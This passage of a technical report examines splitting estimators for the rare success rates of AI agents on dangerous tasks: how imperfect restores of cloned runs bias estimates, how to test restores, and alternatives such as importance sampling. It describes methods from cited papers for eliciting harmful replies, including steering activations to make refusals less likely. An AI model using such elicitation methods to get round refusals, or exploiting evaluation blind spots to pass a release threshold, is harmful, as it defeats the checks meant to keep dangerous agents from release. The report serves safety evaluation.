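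Del Moral and Gerber compare processes partly by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two processes give to the same event. Total variation can be small even when the estimate is far off. In the rare-fault example, it is only 0.01 between a perfect restore and the faulty one, but the estimate is six times too high.

### Which faults raise the estimate and which lower it

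A fault lowers the estimate if it removes something that was helping the agent, and raises it if it removes an obstacle or adds help. For most of the faults in the earlier sections, one direction is more likely.

| What the restore gets wrong | Usual effect on the estimate | When it can go the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs stop | Lower | A program was blocking the agent or using up the machine's memory |
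| Logins expire | Lower | Logging in again also gives the agent a new request allowance |
| The clone loses context or reasoning | Lower | The parent had settled on a bad plan |
| Token, step or time budgets reset | Higher | The agent had already stopped benefiting from more time |
| Lockouts and request limits clear | Higher | The reset also ends a session that the agent needs |
| Files or notes are newer than the snapshot | Higher | The parent broke something after the level |
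| Other clones leave things behind | Higher | They have locked the account or used up a shared allowance |

Running programs can bias the estimate up or down, depending on how the restore handles them. A clone without its parent's programs loses what they held, such as the history of a debugging session (an example from Dong and colleagues). Programs that keep running may hold contents of files the parent wrote after reaching the level, which could confuse the clone or give it part of the solution.

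Most of the evidence on lost context is about the agent's earlier reasoning, since developers have to decide whether to keep it from turn to turn. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) finds that keeping it improves reasoning models' results by about 2–5% on a multi-turn test of tool use. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) also reports consistent gains, largest in tasks such as deep search and software engineering.

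An agent can partly make up for the loss by reasoning again. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests how well agents keep track of a changing situation. Agents that reasoned on every turn made few errors, even when the software removed that reasoning before the next turn. But in longer, sixteen-turn episodes, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced one model's error rate by a further 2.8 percentage points.

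In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to a restore. They kept the state of a task fixed, removed some of the agent's reasoning and let it continue. The agent scored 0.872 with its full history, 0.760 without its latest reasoning and 0.675 without any earlier reasoning. But once it had written the relevant code to disk, clearing the later reasoning made no difference to its score. If this holds more widely, copying a run is safer just after the agent has saved a piece of work than while it is still planning one.

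In a larger test, though, deleting reasoning helped. Wang, Luo and colleagues gave an agent 80 tasks and deleted its past reasoning as it worked. Its average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. Most of the gain came from the 20 security tasks, where the score rose from 44 to 67, while the coding score barely changed. On a larger set that included 60 security tasks, deleting only the more predictable parts of the reasoning raised the security score from 48 to 71 but lowered the coding score from 77 to 71.

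These agents lost reasoning throughout the task, while a clone would lose it only at a restore, so the effect on splitting could be quite different. Still, tests of dangerous abilities often involve security tasks, and an evaluator can't assume that a clone with less of its parent's reasoning will do worse on them, or on tasks that involve talking to people. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average result on three of four kinds of conversation task, including one that measures the donations an agent obtains.

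It is clearer that token budgets affect results. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a longer simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million.

Suppose that ordinary runs have a budget of 10 million tokens and the evaluator uses four levels. If every restore resets the budget, a chain of clones can use up to 50 million tokens before succeeding. Splitting could then give a positive estimate for a task that no ordinary run can complete. The size of the error depends on the task. On a benchmark of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so resetting the budget there would probably change little.

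A single restore often has several of these faults. For example, starting a clone on a new machine with a saved transcript may lose a login and reset the time limit. The evaluator therefore can't conclude that the estimate is cautious or too low merely because the restore loses information.

### Why underestimates are more dangerous

Suppose a developer will release an agent only if its success rate on a dangerous task is below 0.001. The agent in the running example has a true rate of 0.0023, which is over this limit. If the restore loses every database session, the estimate is 0.0004 and the developer releases the agent. The developer would expect 4 successes in 10,000 attempts, but the true average is 23.

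An overestimate has costs too. It can delay the release of a harmless agent or lead the developer to add safeguards that it doesn't need. But the evaluator at least has successful runs to examine, and may notice that the clones used a login they shouldn't have had. An underestimate mostly produces failed runs. These look much like the failures of an agent that lacks the ability, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate them. (For a claim that an agent can do a useful job reliably, an overestimate is the more dangerous error.)

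The problem can get worse as agents improve. AISI finds that newer models benefit more from large budgets, so a fixed limit can hide more of their ability. Incomplete restores could have a similar effect. The newer agent, for example, has a live session in half of its entry states and succeeds 21% of the time on average across all entry states. If the restore loses every session, clones of both the old and the new agent succeed 2% of the time. The clones' results then show no improvement, even though the new agent is almost twice as likely as the old one to complete the task after the level.

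Underestimates can also multiply from stage to stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor decides at the start whether an agent's attempts all succeed or all fail. Suppose the factor is favourable 1% of the time, perhaps because one network in a hundred has a serious misconfiguration. An agent that passes the first milestone must be on such a network, so it will also pass the second, and its chance of passing both is 0.01. An evaluator who tests each milestone on a newly prepared network finds a pass rate of 0.01 for each and multiplies them to get 0.0001, which is a hundred times too low.

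Splitting has the same error if each restore picks a new network at random. This error is in addition to the underestimate that Højmark and colleagues found when runs bypass the milestones.

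## Testing a restore and working without a faithful one

An evaluator can catch many of these errors by experiment. If restores are faithful, certain averages must agree, so a large enough difference between them shows that something has gone wrong.

### Continued parents against restored clones

The most direct test compares the two averages in the condition for unbiasedness. When a run reaches the level, the evaluator saves its entry state, lets the original continue undisturbed and starts one clone from the saved copy. The originals succeed at an average rate of E[h(X)] and the clones at E[Kh(X)]. The original and its clone need separate copies of any outside service, or they may interfere with each other.

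How many runs this takes depends on the size of the difference. To distinguish success chances p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. The evaluator then has an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the difference, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. For 0.5 against 0.4, this comes to about 390 runs per group. Twenty clones from each of 20 parents wouldn't count as 400 independent runs, because clones of the same parent share an entry state.

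Comparing each clone with its own parent can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose half the entry states have a success chance of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and the restore lowers each chance by a fifth. The averages are again 0.5 and 0.4, but about 190 pairs are enough because pairing removes much of the variation between parents.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that the restore is faithful. If both groups of 390 succeed exactly half the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends 7 percentage points on either side of zero. Comparing the groups separately for each kind of entry state, such as those with and without a live database session, can reveal faults whose opposite effects cancel out in the overall average.

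### Interrupting runs without copying them

The evaluator can also save a run, shut it down, restore it once and let it finish. This test involves no extra clones or weights, so the success rate should match that of uninterrupted runs. It separates the effects of restoring from those of copying. If interrupted runs succeed as often as uninterrupted ones but batches of 50 clones don't, the clones are probably interfering with each other.

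Restoring a run several times can make a small fault easier to detect. If each restore cuts the chance of success by a relative 5%, one restore would lower a success rate of 0.5 to 0.475, which takes about 6,300 runs per group to detect. Ten restores in one run would lower it to 0.30, which takes only about 93 runs per group. This works only if each restore does new damage. Repeating a restore that loses the agent's only password would not help, because all the damage happens the first time.

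### Changing the levels and the number of clones

An unbiased estimator has the same average whatever levels and copying factors the evaluator chooses. If every restore removes 10% of the success chance, the estimate will be 10% too low with one level and 34% too low with four, so changing the number of levels can reveal the loss. Changing the number of clones tests for interference between them. Moving a level can reveal a loss that happens only once, such as a lost database session, because a restore from a point before the agent opens the session can't lose it.

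In simulations by Bréhier and colleagues, the correct algorithm's average stayed at about 0.00036 however many runs it used. An incorrect version, which sometimes copied a run from a state exactly at the current level instead of beyond it, averaged 0.000326 with 100 runs and 0.000296 with 10. Someone who didn't know the true value could still have told that the procedure was wrong because the average changed with the number of runs.

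However, results can disagree even when there is no fault. In their hardest two-route simulation, the confidence intervals from three importance functions still did not overlap after six million repetitions of a correct algorithm. They take this as a sign that the calculation needs more repetitions. An evaluator who can run an agent experiment only ten times will find it hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from a faulty restore or from chance.

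### The tests work best where splitting is least needed

All these comparisons rely on counting successes, but evaluators use splitting because successes are rare. In the running example, runs that reach the level succeed with an average probability of 0.115. Detecting a restore that lowers this probability by a fifth takes about 2,750 runs per group. Each entry state provides only one uninterrupted continuation, and only 2% of runs reach the level, so the evaluator would have to start about 137,000 runs. That is more than three times the 43,000 needed to estimate p directly with a 10% relative error.

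As a practical compromise, the evaluator can test the restore on an easier version of the task. For example, hints could raise the agent's chance of success to about 0.5 while the machine, tools and services stay the same. The evaluator then has to argue that the restore works equally well on the hard version. That argument is the weak point, because the easy version may never produce the unusual states that rare successful runs pass through.

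Another compromise is to count how many runs reach the next level instead of how many finish the task. This gives more successes, but it misses damage that matters only later. A clone without an administrator's password might reach the next level as often as its parent but be unable to take the final step.

### Copying only at quiet moments

If a restore can't bring back some part of the state, the evaluator can copy runs at points when that part is empty or irrelevant. *SPROUT* already branches only between turns. An evaluator could also require, for example, that no program started by the agent is running, no connection is open and no request is waiting for an answer.

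After a run reaches the level, the evaluator lets it continue until the next quiet moment and then copies it. This keeps the estimate unbiased as long as the rule for recognising a quiet moment uses only what has already happened. Some runs may never reach a quiet moment, perhaps because the agent keeps a server running until the end. The evaluator should let these runs finish uncopied and count each success R times, since dropping them would skew the sample.

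The harness can also create quiet moments by forbidding background programs, as *SPROUT*'s does, or outside connections, but the evaluation then measures a restricted agent. Running the restricted and ordinary agents on easier tasks would give some idea of how much the restriction hurts performance, though it could hurt much more on a hard task that needs a server.

### Starting every run from the beginning

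Plain repeated runs avoid copying altogether. If all n independent runs fail, the largest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand failures therefore give an upper bound of 0.003, and showing that p is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs without a success. With one success, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. These bounds require independent runs under the right starting conditions, but no theory of state. Their drawback is the number of runs required, since a bound of 0.0001 takes 30,000 failures.

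Drawing more samples can reveal harmful answers that a single run misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. When the software always picked the most likely token, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74.0% of them.

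A more ambitious method avoids copying a run midway by rerunning whole attempts with altered random inputs. A run is determined by its starting point and a list of random numbers, some used to choose tokens and others used by the environment. The evaluator takes a run that reached the level, changes a few of its numbers and runs the task again from the beginning. If the new run also reaches the level, it replaces the old one; otherwise the evaluator keeps the old one. Repeating this many times produces varied runs that reached the level, and the share of them that also reach the next level estimates the chance of getting from one level to the next.

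The method is valid even if the evaluator can't control every random input. Inputs outside their control, such as network delays, can take fresh values on each rerun, provided those values follow the usual probabilities. As with replay, many reruns may then no longer reach the level. If the evaluator controls none of the inputs, every rerun is an ordinary attempt and the method has no advantage over direct sampling. This is a serious limit for hosted models, which may not repeat an answer even with the same seed.

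*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a method of this family to text. The method keeps the prompt fixed and repeatedly proposes edits to the model's completion, accepting or rejecting each one, so that it gradually moves towards unusual completions. Yang and colleagues tested it on events whose probabilities they had calculated independently. The method was accurate for moderately frequent events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times the computing they gave their own method. Small edits may never lead from the completions it has found to very different completions in which the event also occurs.

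### Choosing between proposed actions

An evaluator can also steer a run without returning to an earlier state, by choosing among several actions that the agent proposes. When Zainullina and colleagues always took the most promising action, their Qwen-based agent's success rate on 50 software tasks rose from 22.8% to 32.4%. This is useful for solving tasks, but the resulting score is for a better agent than the one under test.

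Choosing at random and correcting for the choice removes this bias. Let the model propose K actions from the same context, and let the software execute action j with probability gⱼ, where every gⱼ is above zero. The run's weight is then multiplied by 1/(K·gⱼ). If f(aⱼ) is the probability of success after action aⱼ, the average weighted result is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_j\,\frac{f(a_j)}{K\,g_j}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f(a_j)$$

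This is the plain average over the model's own proposals, so the estimate is unbiased. The calculation needs neither snapshots nor token probabilities, and it works with tools because the software executes only one action. It also corrects the error in the expert best-of-N method that Højmark and colleagues tested, provided the expert's preference changes the odds of each choice without fully determining it.

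If there are two proposals and the more promising one has an 80% chance of being executed, choosing it multiplies the run's weight by 0.625, and choosing the other multiplies it by 2.5. If every success comes from choosing the more promising action five times, successes become about ten times as frequent and each counts about a tenth as much. But the weights vary more with every choice. After 50 choices, a few runs with very large weights would dominate the result, so this method suits tasks with a few recognisable turning points.

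### Sampling from a less cautious model

Changing the model can make a rare event much more common. In importance sampling, the evaluator samples from an altered model and weights each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues made refusals less likely by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations. They estimated the probability of a harmful reply to a given request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling would need. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

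Yang and colleagues instead trained changes to the model's weights. In their main tests, they estimated the probability that a particular token would appear in up to 50 tokens of output from GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model. For probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training. After training, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the true value, which is imprecise but useful for such rare events.

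The gains were much smaller for events with several parts. The largest gain was 35-fold when three words had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the most common ordered event, which had a probability of 0.0026, the method needed about 60 times as much computing as direct sampling. Training used 38,400 sampled outputs, close to the 43,000 complete runs needed to estimate the running example's similar success rate directly to within 10%.

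Neither paper tests agents with tools, but the mathematics carries over. The probability of a whole run is a product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The environment follows the same rules whichever model acts, so its factors cancel in the ratio. If π′ gives the altered model's probabilities, the weight is

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid c_t)}{\pi'(a_t\mid c_t)}$$

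Each run starts from the beginning and continues to the end, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the state of a database or a half-finished program. The evaluator does need both models' probabilities for every token, including hidden reasoning, so in practice they must either be the developer or use models with open weights.

Length is the bigger obstacle. Suppose each token independently changes the logarithm of the weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 50 tokens, the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample 61% of its size. With 50,000 tokens, it provides practically no information. Angell and colleagues already let the altered model write only the first part of a reply and then switch back to the original. An agent version would probably have to use the altered model for only a few decisive messages.

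### Splitting text and splitting activations

Some recent estimators copy partial results, but only where copying is easy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of partly written answers at regular intervals and group them by how promising they look. They then copy answers in some groups and drop them in others, keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups. The prompt and the tokens written so far make up the whole state, so every restore is exact.

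In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The two best versions of the method were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Averaged over 40 repetitions, their estimates were within 4% of the reference value. This was partly luck, because the estimates varied so much that an average of 40 has a standard error of about 25%.

The method also draws every sample from the original model, so evaluators can reuse the samples if they later widen their definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, the versions guided by the model's internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference value. Angell and colleagues' method, tuned for the old definition, gave an estimate 58% too low.

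Liu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this kind of sampling is unbiased even for processes without the Markov property. A faithful restore is still needed, because an agent's text alone isn't enough to recover a login or a file the agent has written.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* has even less bearing on agents. Its method uses a model's activations to estimate how often a given token is the model's top prediction on random inputs, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in models with one to four layers. The estimate is unbiased only to the extent that a fitted formula matches the real distribution of those activations.

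### Correcting an upper bound

An evaluator who can't avoid imperfect restores can still report a bound, as long as the bound includes their possible effect. Suppose a splitting experiment with five levels gives an upper bound of 0.0001 on the average estimate, and each restore removes at most 30% of the success chance. The average estimate is then at least 0.7⁵ times the true rate, so

$$p\le\frac{0.0001}{0.7^5}\approx 0.0006$$

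The corrected bound is six times the original. It allows for losses at every level, and restores that help the agent only make the bound more conservative. A 10% loss per restore would give a bound of 0.00017, and a 50% loss would give 0.0032.

If the limit for releasing an agent is 0.001, the evaluator can also report how large a loss per restore would change the decision. Here the corrected bound reaches the limit when each restore removes 37% of the success chance, so a reader who doubts the 30% figure can judge how much room for error it leaves.

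The 30% has to come from evidence about success rates, such as a comparison of parents with clones at each level, not from a count of missing files. If the true success chance is 0.5 and the restores are perfect, about 160 runs per group at each level give an 80% chance, for each level separately, of ruling out a loss above 30%, with 95% joint confidence across the five results. If the success chance is 0.115, this takes about 1,200 runs per group at each level.

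Interrupting each run at all five levels requires fewer runs than testing the levels separately and can give a tighter bound. Suppose 50 of 100 interrupted runs and 50 of 100 uninterrupted runs succeed on an easier task. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the five restores together remove at most about 21% of the chance of success. If that result carries over to the hard task, the corrected bound is 0.00013 instead of 0.0006.

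That condition needs its own argument, based on comparing the programs, logins and outside services in the two tasks. The chances of error can also add up, so if the original bound and the limit on losses each hold with 95% confidence, the corrected bound is guaranteed only 90% confidence. Using 97.5% for each restores the usual 95%.

### What to disclose about restores

Readers can't judge a splitting estimate from the number alone. An evaluator should publish at least the following:

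- what each restore covers, including the context, disk, memory, outside services, random number generators and remaining budgets, and what it leaves out
- the rule for choosing when to copy a run, and the number of runs that reached a level but never produced a clone
- the number of parents and clones at each level, and how many different parents the successes came from
- the number of failed restores and what the evaluator did about them
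- the delay between saving a run and starting its clones, and whether the clones shared accounts or hardware
- any restrictions or simulated services that ordinary runs of the agent wouldn't have
- the results of the restore tests, with their sample sizes and the tasks involved
- the bound before and after correction, with the assumed loss per restore and the evidence for it
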